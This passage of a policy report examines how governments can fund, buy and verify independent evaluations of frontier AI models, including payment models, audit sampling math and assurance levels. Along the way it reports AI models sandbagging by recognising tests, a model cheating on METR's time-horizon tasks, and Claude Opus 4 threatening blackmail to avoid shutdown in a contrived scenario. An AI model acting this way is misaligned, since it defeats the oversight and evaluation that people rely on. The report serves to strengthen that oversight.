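Paying for more attempts raises a score even if the evaluator is honest about each one. If chance alone moves a model's score by about 3 points (one standard deviation) from one attempt to the next, the best of ten attempts will be about 4.6 points above the model's true average. Dave and colleagues cite a case in which Meta privately tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before releasing Llama 4.

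The simulation compared the commercial evaluator with an ordinary one under two setups. In one, fixed rules determined every decision. In the other, language models played the developers, the regulator and the funders.

| | Fixed rules, 30 runs | Language models, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Market concentration, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Up 0.041 | Down 0.029 |
| Chance of such a result if there were no effect | About 20% | Too few runs to say |
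| Gap between published scores and user satisfaction | No comparable figure | Up 0.010 |
| Share of budgets spent on safety | No comparable figure | Down 0.011 |

The two methods give conflicting results on whether selling services to developers would strengthen the market leaders. Dave and colleagues say that neither result is established, and another two runs could easily come out differently. Both runs widened the gap between scores and what users got, as paid retries would be expected to do. But the researchers had removed the usual reporting delay to show the mechanism at its strongest.

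The simulation is therefore weak evidence about the market. It also omits the form of capture that most worries a public buyer, because its evaluator sells extra attempts and inside knowledge but never softens a verdict. The lesson about attempts is still useful because it follows from simple statistics. An evaluator should report every score, how many times it tested the model, and which versions it tested. In tests for dangerous abilities, a developer would want the lowest score to count rather than the highest.

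### Who should choose and who should pay

The main payment models differ in who chooses the evaluator, who pays it, and what it might lose by reporting bad news.

| Model | Who chooses | Who pays | What may depend on the finding | Example or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | The developer | The developer | The next contract, access and other business | Anthropic and Accenture's Faculty |
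| Donations | The evaluator, if the developer agrees | Donors | Access, free computing and the next donation | METR's Hugging Face investigation |
| Public buyer pays | The public buyer | Taxpayers | The next public contract, and access unless a law guarantees it | The European Commission's tender |
| Pooled levy with assignment | An independent administrator | All developers, by a formula | The administrator's approval | The common fund of Kalkar and colleagues |
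| Insurer pays | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer's next contract | Weil's compulsory liability insurance |

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Anthropic had proposed this in its Advanced AI Framework in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

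The urgency is a fair excuse for a few months, but it becomes weaker each year that Anthropic keeps the arrangement. Without waiting for a government, the company could pay a fixed sum into an account that somebody else controls and let them choose the evaluator.

Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture described its $1 billion more broadly, as an investment in AI safety. Neither figure is the evaluation fee, so neither shows how much Faculty would lose if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

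A developer can pay an evaluator without explicitly tying the fee to the result. The researchers asked for this in their September public letter on embedded evaluators, and Illinois will require it of auditors. But few companies would offer a bonus for good news anyway, because it would be too embarrassing. A more realistic danger is that the developer can hire a different evaluator the next year. Banning result-based fees doesn't affect that danger, but a non-renewable three-year contract would reduce it.

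An evaluator with enough donated money can refuse bad terms or publish a report that ends its relationship with a developer. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so if each cost $400,000 a year, including computing, $71 million would last about three and a half years. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, for which it provided two employees and a contractor.

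Evaluators funded by donations still need developers to invite them. METR and Redwood admitted that concern about deterring future invitations influenced how they wrote that report. Donations also give the public no say over what gets tested. If donors care mainly about loss of control, a government worried about election manipulation will have to pay for that evaluation itself. Developers also get the work for free, though they could easily afford to pay for it.

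OpenAI's November assessors don't all have the same financial arrangement. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, and METR's policy rules out payment for risk assessments, but Goodfire is a company doing work that mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers. Buyers reading the programme's reports should check each assessor's terms, because "independent" may mean something different in each report.

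Investors are another source of money. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how well models perform industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August. CNBC reports that it has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. The money could make an evaluator less dependent on any one customer for a while. But investors expect a return, so if most of the revenue eventually comes from developers, the conflict of interest returns and the evaluator is under even more pressure to please them. A company that sells mainly to businesses choosing between models would have a better incentive, since those customers lose money if a score is too flattering.

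An evaluator paid by a government doesn't need the developer's money, but the government may also prefer a particular finding. A ministry that has promised to attract AI companies may prefer a reassuring report, while a regulator that wants a bigger budget may prefer an alarming one. Publishing the test plan before the results makes it harder to skew the findings either way, because outsiders can see if the evaluator dropped a test or changed a threshold.

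A pooled levy comes closest to the Gujarat model. It should be compulsory, because if one of five equal contributors left, the pool would lose a fifth of its money. Each developer's contribution should depend on something like revenue or computing, and never on how many problems the evaluator found. If five developers each paid $20 million a year, the pool would have $100 million, ten times CAISI's budget. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would be paying 0.1% of it. The administrator would take over the developers' current power to choose evaluators, so it should publish every assignment, and developers should have no vote on who gets the work.

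Weil acknowledges that an insurer's interest in accuracy does not extend to losses above the maximum it could have to pay. Insurance could therefore fund part of the testing, but a government would still need another source of money to test for the worst risks.

### Arrangements a public buyer can make now

A public buyer can prevent a developer from choosing the evaluator it pays for without waiting for a levy. If a developer wants to sell its model to the government, the contract could require it to pay a fixed sum into a public account. The buyer would then pick an evaluator at random from the qualified ones, excluding any with large business ties to the developer. This would apply the Gujarat scheme on a small scale, using leverage the government already has.

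The fee should cover the full cost of thorough work and be due when that work is done, whatever the evaluator finds. Holding back a large part of the fee to punish mistakes would be unwise, since few evaluators could afford the amounts that the vigilant-incentive calculation requires. The prospect of future assignments can create some of the same pressure. An evaluator that missed something its test plan should have caught, or raised an alarm without evidence, would be left out of the draw for a year.

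The buyer should also pay for the evaluator's computing. If the developer supplies it free, the evaluator has to ask for more whenever a test looks promising, and each request reveals what the evaluator has found. The developer's servers may be the only place to run an unreleased model, but the buyer can still pay the ordinary price to use them and put the amount in the contract.

Until pooled funding exists, Anthropic intends to use different funding arrangements for different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Faculty, which Anthropic pays, and METR, which covers its own costs, could answer the same question about the same model without seeing each other's drafts. A difference between their reports wouldn't prove that funding caused it, because the teams also differ in skill and access. But a government that read both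 would know which judgement calls to ask about.

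## Checking results and what it costs

A government that receives an evaluation still has to check whether it can rely on the results. The cost of doing so, called the verification cost, comes on top of the price of the evaluation. Some parts of an AI evaluation are almost as easy to check as factory smoke was in Gujarat, but others are harder to check than to carry out.

### Four ways a result can be wrong

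Judging whether a report is reliable involves four questions, and a report that does well on three of them can still mislead the buyer.

| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the evaluator run the tests as reported? | Logs showing the model version, settings, dates and number of attempts | The records |
| Did it grade the answers correctly? | The transcripts, the grading rule, and fresh grades for a sample | The records and an expert in the subject |
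| Did it elicit everything the model can do? | Scores at rising computing budgets, a list of methods tried, another team's attempt | The model, computing and skilled testers |
| Do the scores bear on the real risk? | A threat model, human baselines, uplift studies, incidents after release | People, realistic settings and often months |

The checks take more work further down the table. Checking how the tests were run and graded takes only time and expertise, because the logs and transcripts already exist. Checking elicitation requires new work on the model, and the answer is never final because a better method might always draw out more of the model's capabilities. The checker needs evidence from outside the test to learn about the real risk.

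Ordinary differences in how companies run a test can make their scores impossible to compare. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists several models' scores side by side on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, only the scores of two earlier Anthropic models were comparable. Anthropic has also switched between averaging five and ten attempts on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These changes aren't necessarily dishonest, and a reader with the logs can find them quickly.

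Elicitation is harder to check because a model may hide what it can do. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that some models recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The transcripts may then look like genuine failure. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access to deal with this, including to the model's internal workings.

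Even when evaluators elicit a model's full capabilities, their results may not predict what happens after release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results apply much beyond the settings in which the model was tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that evaluations are less accurate for groups of agents than for a single model, because more things can affect the result.

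To check whether an evaluation is relevant, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, tell policymakers to ask what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. They show how people use GPQA scores to support inflated claims about a model's ability to reason. An official can compare the claims with the tests in an hour, using the report's summary and list of tests. The comparison can expose a claim that the tests don't support, but a good match doesn't prove that the danger is real.

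### Six checks, from cheapest to dearest

Suppose a public buyer has paid an evaluator to run 200 specified tests with ten attempts at each, which gives 2,000 transcripts. Experts cost €100 an hour. Each attempt uses 10 million tokens at €5 per million, so it costs €50. These figures and the costs in the table are illustrative. The second evaluator carries out a separate, open-ended search for dangerous behaviour.

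| Check | Work involved | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | One expert for a day | €800 |
| Regrade a random sample | 59 transcripts at 15 minutes each | About €1,500 |
| Plant hidden control items | 50 items at two hours each | €10,000 |
| Rerun part of the test | 20 of the 200 tests, plus two weeks of an engineer's time | €18,000 |
| Hire a second evaluator | Four people for three weeks, plus €12,000 of computing | €60,000 |
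| Replicate everything | All 2,000 attempts, plus 1,000 hours of work | €200,000 |

Someone reading the logs should look for missing attempts, the wrong model version, refusals and broken tools. If a tool crashed and the evaluator counted the attempt as a failure, the model will look safer than it is. The developer's usage records give an independent count of the evaluator's attempts. If transcripts are missing without a good reason, the buyer should assume they would have weakened the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors treat a developer's unjustified refusal of access the same way.

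For regrading, the buyer gives a sample of transcripts to an expert who hasn't seen the original grades. This tests whether the evaluator applied its grading rule consistently, but not whether the rule was sensible.

Hidden control items are cases whose answers the buyer already knows. The buyer can mix 50 transcripts with known grades into the evaluator's pile and count how many the evaluator gets wrong. To test a team that searches for misbehavior, the buyer can give it an open-weight model that somebody has secretly trained to misbehave in a particular way. If the team reports finding nothing, its similar reports on other models are weaker evidence that those models have no problems.

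Evaluators can also hide test questions from developers. Gasser et al. (2026) warn in *AI's Measurement Trap* that as companies and their models learn what evaluators look for, models can get better at the tests without becoming safer. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyses this as a game. A developer has no reason to improve at anything outside a fixed, published set of tasks. When the evaluator instead draws tasks at random from a hidden set, the developer does best by improving at everything it thinks might come up.

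A single random task gives a very noisy score, so the evaluator needs to draw many, but the developer learns more about the remaining tasks from each one revealed. In Truong and colleagues' model, the most that society can lose from this learning grows in proportion to *m*/(*m* + *F*), where *m* is the number of tasks revealed so far and *F* is the number that exist. With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 revealed in each round, this limit reaches a sixth of its maximum after four rounds and half after twenty. Evaluators can counteract the loss by adding tasks on subjects they had missed. Truong and colleagues assume that the developer wants a high score. On a test for dangerous abilities, the developer would usually want a low score, and hiding the questions would make it harder to train the AI model to refuse only what the evaluator asks.

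Rerunning part of a test is simple, but the results will rarely match exactly. If a model's true success rate is 30% and each team makes 100 attempts, chance alone will often produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points. With ten attempts each, the gap could be about 40 points. The buyer should decide how large a gap matters before seeing either result. The rerun must also use the same version of the model, so the access agreement should require the developer to keep that version available until checks are finished.

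A rerun can also test elicitation if the second team uses a larger computing budget. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the computing for 20 tests would cost €100,000 instead of €10,000. The extra spending may still be worthwhile, since the same tenfold increase in tokens improved performance by up to 59% in one of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

A second evaluator is most useful for open-ended searches, where the buyer can't just repeat the work. The overlap between two teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many problems both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and six are the same. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so it probably found about half of all the problems, which suggests that there are about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so they have missed about four. This estimate is usually too low because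 some problems are easy for everyone to find. It also requires the teams to work separately. The buyer should let them publish their disagreements, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends.

Full replication is seldom worth the money, because the second team will repeat any mistakes in the original tests. The €200,000 also excludes human baselines. The UK institute estimated that its simulated network attack would take a person 20 hours. Five experts would need 100 hours in total for a task of that length, which would cost €10,000 at the same illustrative rate. Baselines for 20 such tasks would cost another €200,000.

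Some of these costs fall if the buyer's own staff took part in the original work.

### How many transcripts to regrade

If the evaluator has graded 5% of its transcripts wrongly, each randomly chosen transcript has a 95% chance of being graded correctly. The chance that *n* checks find no errors is therefore 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 59 checks, so 59 checks give the buyer at least a 95% chance of finding an error. If only 1% of the grades are wrong, the buyer needs 299 checks for the same probability. At the illustrative rate of 15 minutes per check, the cost rises from about €1,500 to about €7,500.

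To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, a reviewer needs to check roughly three divided by the error rate transcripts, chosen at random. This number hardly depends on how many transcripts there are, unless the total is small. At a 1% error rate, the rule gives 300 checks, but 211 are enough for a set of 400 transcripts with four errors.

Finding no errors in a sample of 59 grades is good evidence that the error rate is below 5%, but 4% of all the grades could still be wrong. The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every error. If the checker misses one in five, the buyer needs 74 checks instead of 59.

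Checking a random sample of transcripts works well for verifying an average score but poorly for catching a rare event that would change the decision. In a test of whether a model can ever complete an attack, wrongly grading the only success as a failure reverses the answer. A random sample of 59 from 2,000 transcripts has about a 3% chance of including that success. The buyer should have someone read every transcript from the hardest tasks and randomly sample the rest.

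The buyer also needs to know why an error happened. An expert's misreading of one answer may affect nothing else, but an automated grader that rejects every answer written in a particular format may have misgraded hundreds of transcripts. The evaluator should find the cause and regrade everything it could have affected.

### How often to check an evaluator

An evaluator may be glad when someone finds its innocent mistakes, but one that has deliberately skimped on the work will not want to be caught. The buyer has to check often enough to make skimping unprofitable.

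In an illustrative example, an evaluator saves €150,000 by skimping, and a check costing €60,000 detects this three times in four. An evaluator that is caught loses €400,000 in payments and future work. If the buyer checked every job, an evaluator that skimped would expect to lose €300,000. Checking half of all jobs reduces that expected loss to €150,000, the same amount skimping saves, so the buyer must check at least half to make skimping unprofitable. If an evaluator that is caught loses only €200,000, the buyer must check every job.

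| | Detection costs the evaluator €400,000 | Detection costs the evaluator €200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from skimping if the buyer checks every job | €300,000 | €150,000 |
| Share of jobs the buyer must check | Half | All |
| Expected cost of checking, per job | €30,000 | €60,000 |

The share of jobs the buyer needs to check equals the evaluator's savings from skimping, divided by the product of the chance that a check detects it and the evaluator's loss if caught. If that share is more than one, even checking every job won't deter the evaluator. In the right-hand column, the evaluator only breaks even by being honest, so the buyer has no margin for error.

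The buyer can check fewer jobs if each check is more likely to catch skimping. If a check caught it 90% of the time, the buyer in the left-hand column would need to check only about 42% of jobs, so it could pay up to €72,000 per check without spending more overall. Buyers may also need fewer checks on a small nonprofit that depends on public contracts than on a large consultancy that would be barely affected by losing those contracts.

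A harsh penalty is dangerous if honest evaluators can trigger it. Two careful teams can get different scores by chance, so the buyer should penalise only failures the evaluator controls, such as missing transcripts, overstated numbers of attempts or false claims about which methods it tried.

The reasoning is related to costly state verification, an economic model that Robert Townsend introduced in a 1979 paper. In the model, one person knows how much a project has earned, and an investor can find out only by paying for an audit. If the parties must fix in advance which reports lead to an audit, the best contract looks like a loan. The borrower pays a set amount, and the lender audits only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay it. Townsend also showed that random audits can be better still.

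In Townsend's model, the lender checks the claim that saves the borrower money. The equivalent claim from an evaluator is usually "we found nothing", because it takes the least work to produce and a developer will like it. If an evaluator instead reports that a model completed an attack, an expert can inspect the transcript fairly cheaply. A buyer should therefore spend most of its checking budget on reports of finding nothing. Unlike Townsend's audits, which always reveal the truth, the check in our example misses a quarter of the cases in which an evaluator skimped.

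If deterrence works, the checks will find almost nothing, and after a few years someone in the finance department will propose cutting them. The buyer should therefore write the share of jobs it will check into its contracts. It should choose those jobs at random after the evaluator has delivered its reports.

### Paying for a detailed check only after a warning sign

A buyer can save money by choosing which jobs to check after a quick look at each one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies an organisation that pays an AI provider to generate text but can't see which model the provider uses, so the provider could use a cheaper model and keep the difference. The organisation first gets a rough signal for free, such as the length of the answer. It can then pay for a more accurate judgement, perhaps from a human reviewer. An adaptive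 contract sets out in advance which signals will lead to a detailed check and how much the provider will earn after each possible result.

For an AI evaluation, the logs could supply the rough signal. The buyer might order a detailed check if transcripts are missing, if a new model scores worse than its predecessor, or if a score falls just below the threshold for action. Suppose 20% of honest jobs show one of these warning signs, compared with 80% of skimped jobs. With the €400,000 penalty, an evaluator that skimped would expect to lose €240,000, well above the €150,000 it saves. The buyer would spend an average of €12,000 per honest job on detailed checks, compared with €30,000 if it checked half of all jobs at random.

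The saving depends on how well the signs work. If only 40% of skimped jobs showed one, the expected loss would fall to €120,000 and skimping would pay. The buyer could fix this by also checking one in six of the jobs without a warning sign, at a total cost of about €20,000 per honest job. A mixture of warning signs and random checks is probably the best choice for most buyers, since evaluators will learn which signs to avoid. (These figures are illustrative too.)

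In one example from Saig and colleagues, good work is worth 2 to the buyer and costs the provider 1, so it creates a gain of 1. The first signal reveals nothing, so the buyer has to do a detailed check to get good work. The check costs 1, which uses up the whole gain.

Saig and colleagues also find that random checks can look unrealistically cheap in theory. The buyer can keep raising the promised reward for passing a check while checking less often, until checking costs almost nothing. Large penalties have the same effect in our example. If getting caught cost the evaluator €4 million, the buyer would need to check only one job in 20, for €3,000 per job, but few evaluators could pay €4 million. Saig and colleagues avoid this result by assuming either that the buyer can't commit to a checking rate or that an inspected job never earns more than an uninspected one.

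These contracts were designed for text generation and don't transfer easily to safety evaluation. They depend on better work making good results more likely at both stages of checking, but in a safety evaluation, a poor search for dangerous abilities may still lead to a polished report. The detailed check is also weaker than for text, because no reviewer can establish that a model has no undiscovered dangerous ability, whereas a programmer can run generated code to see whether it works.

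When the two signals are independent, the cheapest contract that gets the best work pays for at most one combination of results. A large AI provider might accept such all-or-nothing pay, but a small evaluator could do everything right and still go bankrupt. Such pay would also reward the evaluator for whatever finding the contract specified. A public buyer should keep the fee fixed and use warning signs only to decide what to check.

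Finally, the developer isn't a party to these contracts, and the evaluator's access may have ended by the time someone notices something suspicious in the logs. A buyer that plans to check selectively should have the developer agree in advance to a second period of access, even if the buyer seldom uses it.

### What the assurance levels mean

Besides deciding how far to trust the evaluator, a buyer has to know how much the evaluator accepted from the developer without checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this.

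| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions through an API and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard methods reveal; glaring gaps in safety practices | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of logs and interviews across the company | Negligence; favourable results chosen selectively | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
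| AAL-3, high | Several years; every model, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; computing records that nobody can secretly alter, and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

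The paper calls these cost estimates very uncertain. Many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or promote audits, so they might benefit from demand for the higher levels. In January 2026, the paper considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. It said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments started soon.

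An AAL-1 auditor may run its own tests but largely accepts what the company says about everything else. Such an auditor would accept a statement like OpenAI's assurance that it had fixed the problems from its monitoring pilot. An AAL-2 auditor reproduces a sample of the company's own evaluations, looks for sandbagging, and confirms that the model it tested is the one the company has released. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but its agreement limits it to four claims and to staff OpenAI has approved.

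A buyer can ask for a high level and still have the wrong system audited. The paper warns that auditors could correctly approve a company's best-known model but miss a riskier one that the company uses internally. An audit's conclusion can also become misleading within days if the company changes a filter or adds a tool. The paper recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding would no longer hold.

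Results that expire so quickly are expensive to keep up to date. If five developers each release a model every two months, one AAL-1 audit per release would cost between $9 million and $18 million a year. CAISI's whole budget is $10 million. The European Commission's lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, worth €600,000 a year, would cover one such audit, or perhaps two at the lowest price. A government with a budget of that size should pay for full audits of the most capable models and rely on cheaper automated tests for the others.

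The levels describe the auditor's access and methods, but a careless auditor can do poor work at any level. The paper therefore also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors. Until a body like this exists, a public buyer has to do the sampling and reruns itself or pay someone else to do them.

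### Honest results that mislead

METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how cheating is scored. The estimate was 11.3 hours under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, 71 hours with the cheating left out, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. The evaluation would still pass most of the checks in this section, since anyone who regraded the transcripts by the usual rule should get a result close to 11.3 hours.

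The confidence interval around the 11.3-hour estimate covers uncertainty within METR's usual method, but not the effect of choosing a different grading rule. It runs from 5 to 40 hours and includes neither of the other two estimates. Discarding the cheating attempts didn't solve the problem either, because it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

A government that saw only METR's lowest figure for GPT-5.6 would have put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest figure is equivalent to almost seven weeks of full-time human work. A buyer can cheaply avoid being misled by a single figure by requiring the evaluator to report its result under every reasonable grading rule, as METR did, and to explain which tasks cause the difference.

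Sometimes a score is wrong because the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to decide whether a model has solved each of its 500 programming problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and the news site The Decoder report that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem correctly could score as low as 84%.

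OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. A reader therefore couldn't tell whether a score was too high or too low. Rerunning the benchmark would have reproduced both errors. Someone had to read the problems and tests to find them. A buyer should pay for this kind of review on a sample of questions before using a new test set.

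Behavioural tests can mislead because of how researchers set them up. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave each model access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* points out that the researchers had deliberately tried to produce blackmail by closing off the model's other options one by one. If the model planned to email the chief executive, for example, they could add to the scenario that he was on a plane.

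The transcript is genuine, but it doesn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. A July 2025 report from the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Researchers who run them reply that extreme examples help identify real dangers by showing what a model can do in specific circumstances. That is a good reason to run the tests, but not to treat their results as forecasts. A buyer should ask for a control, such as the same emails without the plan to shut the model down, and for the blackmail rate in each version.

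Better access doesn't remove these problems, because it only gives evaluators the opportunity to collect evidence. METR had deep access at Anthropic, for instance, but readers couldn't check its conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that evaluation results are useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators in.

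Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluations around developers' safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. This makes results easier to check if the claims are precise. Almost any result could be consistent with "Our monitoring is effective", whereas a second team can test whether "Our monitoring catches at least 95% of attempts to disable it" is true. Before paying for an evaluation, the buyer should ask the developer and the evaluator to write down which results would prove the claim false.

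## When a partnership makes an unprofitable evaluation feasible

Some evaluations would be worth more to the public than they cost, but no evaluator can sell them at a profit. A government can cover the shortfall through a procurement contract. If the contract would cost more than the results are worth, a partnership may reduce the cost enough to make the evaluation worthwhile.

### Why useful evaluations go unsold

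Most of the people a safety evaluation protects don't pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of these harms fall on third parties. If a test prevents an attack on a hospital's computers, for example, the patients won't know that the test protected them.

Results are also easy to copy. Ten governments might find the same report useful, but once one pays for it and publishes it, the others can read it for free. Each therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay.

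Tests also lose their value quickly. AI models overtook humans on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, within 18 months of its release. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models this decline. A question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, because a question that they all get right or all get wrong can't distinguish between them. As models improve, the easier questions stop being useful, and questions that leak into training data lose value at any difficulty. In the paper's equations, halving a test's validity quadruples the random part of the variance in its scores.

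An evaluator therefore has little time to recover its spending before it has to write harder questions, which require rarer experts. Esposito and Zhang support this with pay data from micro1, which supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. The premium over experts' usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This suggests that hard questions cost more to write, but a premium of that size would raise a test's wage bill by only about a quarter, and the data also cover many kinds of task besides writing tests.

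Secret tests are especially hard to sell because customers want to see the questions before buying, and showing them risks spoiling the test. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the live questions secret while publishing who wrote them, how the producer checks for leaks and when it retires old questions. This helps an honest seller, though customers still have to trust that the questions are good.

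The paper's main economic result is that private producers spend too little on making tests valid. A producer keeps only a share *α* of the value its test creates, where *α* is between 0 and 1. Each extra euro of spending adds less value than the one before, so society benefits from more spending until the last euro adds one euro of value. The producer stops sooner, when its share of the value added by the last euro equals one euro.

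Suppose that spending *I* thousand euros on a test creates value of 60√*I* thousand euros. The net benefit to society is greatest when spending is €900,000. A producer that keeps half the value spends only €225,000, and one that keeps a fifth spends €36,000.

The proof doesn't show how large the shortfall is in practice, and Esposito and Zhang list the value of *α* as a question for further research. They also assume that producers care only about their own income, whereas nonprofits such as METR build tests partly because they worry about the dangers of AI. A shortage of tests is a reason to spend public money, but not necessarily through a partnership. To choose between a partnership and a contract, a buyer has to compare their costs.

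### The conditions, with an example

The comparison uses seven quantities:

- *F* is the cost of building the test.
- *A* is the cost of obtaining access to the model.
- *V* is the verification cost.
- *R* is the evaluator's other revenue from the test, including sales and donations.
- *B* is the value of the results to the public.
- *K* is the cost of coordinating the partners.
- *d* is the share of *B* that the public loses because partnership makes the evaluator less independent.

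A partnership may have lower access and verification costs, written *A*′ and *V*′.

The market supplies the test without public money if *R* ≥ *F* + *A*. Otherwise, a procurement contract has to cover the evaluator's shortfall of *F* + *A* − *R*, and the buyer must also check the results, so procurement is worthwhile if *B* ≥ *F* + *A* − *R* + *V*. A partnership is worthwhile if (1 − *d*)*B* ≥ *F* + *A*′ − *R* + *V*′ + *K*.

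The table gives an illustration in thousands of euros. The figures are invented, and *d* is 5%.

| | Procurement contract | Partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Building the test | 600 | 600 |
| Access | 400 | 100 |
| Verification | 250 | 100 |
| Coordination | 0 | 150 |
| Other revenue | −200 | −200 |
| Net cost | 1,050 | 750 |
| Value to the public | 900 | 855 |
| Gain or loss | −150 | +105 |

The market doesn't supply this test, because the evaluator would spend 1,000 to earn 200. A contract costs 150 more than the results are worth. The partnership gains 105, but it isn't worthwhile if *d* exceeds about 17%.

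The public value is the hardest figure to estimate. A buyer can multiply the chance that the result changes a decision by the loss the new decision would prevent. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing €900 million of damage is worth €900,000. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely, so a buyer should try several probabilities before relying on a gain of 105.

With the other figures unchanged, tests worth between about €790,000 and €1.05 million are worthwhile only through the partnership. Tests worth less aren't worthwhile under either arrangement. Above that range a contract is also worthwhile, but the partnership remains the better choice up to €6 million. Beyond that, the 5% loss from reduced independence exceeds the partnership's savings. A government should therefore be more willing to pay for an independent evaluator when the result matters more, provided the evaluator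 can get access. A contract can't secure that access at any price if the developer will only work with a partner.

The example also assumes that the evaluator uses the test only once. Using it on a second, equally important model would cost 650 for access and verification and create another 900 of value. Over the two uses, a contract would produce a net gain of 100, so a reusable test is much easier to buy.

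### Are the savings real?

A partnership may shift some of the cost of access from the evaluator to the developer rather than eliminate it. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic provides hardware and office space for the six METR employees with access to its internal systems.

A partnership can also save time. A developer's engineer might answer in an hour a question that would take outsiders a week to work out. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that evaluations typically run under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks. A standing partnership can avoid repeated negotiations, but only if its terms cover later versions of the model.

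The saving on verification is more doubtful. Thurnherr and colleagues list easier oversight as an advantage of developing an evaluation jointly, and government staff who watched the work have less to reconstruct afterwards. But in the earlier verification example, reading logs and regrading a sample cost only a few thousand euros. To save €150,000, the partners would have to give up a much larger check, such as a second evaluator or a full replication. Those checks are valuable because people who didn't do the original work carry them out, so partners who drop them because they worked together are probably just checking less.

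A partnership may also make checking easier for its members but not for anyone else. METR could examine evidence inside Anthropic that readers of its redacted report never saw. If parliament, other governments or the public also have to rely on a result, the buyer should consider how hard it is for them to check it. The buyer can test whether a partnership makes checking easier by hiding the same known errors in the work of a joint team and a contractor, then comparing how many the checkers find under each arrangement.

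Coordination is also costly. About nine weeks passed between Sam Altman's promise of embedded evaluators and OpenAI's November agreements. If four people had worked full-time on the talks at €2,500 a week each, their work would have cost about €90,000 before any testing.

The example leaves out the coordination that a good contract also needs. All the AI firms in Bowne's survey said it was important to be able to communicate with the end user during a government contract, and more than two-thirds called it extremely important. They were talking about supplying AI, but an evaluator also needs to learn which decisions its results will inform. A partnership may therefore add less than 150 in coordination costs compared with a contract.

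The cost of building a test varies widely. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, cost at least $566,000 to build. That figure covers about 12,000 hours of expert review across 44 occupations but none of the time experts spent writing the tasks. The paper reports only low-to-medium confidence in the estimate, but it suggests that $600,000 is realistic for an expert-built test.

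The same paper puts the cost of a synthetic alternative at under $1,000. Building *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of whether coding agents do harmful things, cost about $1,224 in payments for the AI models that generated and screened candidate tasks. The final test includes 150 of the 1,046 candidates. Neither cost includes researchers' salaries, and cheaper tasks may be worse. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* acknowledges that GDPval may still be the better test because of the quality of its data.

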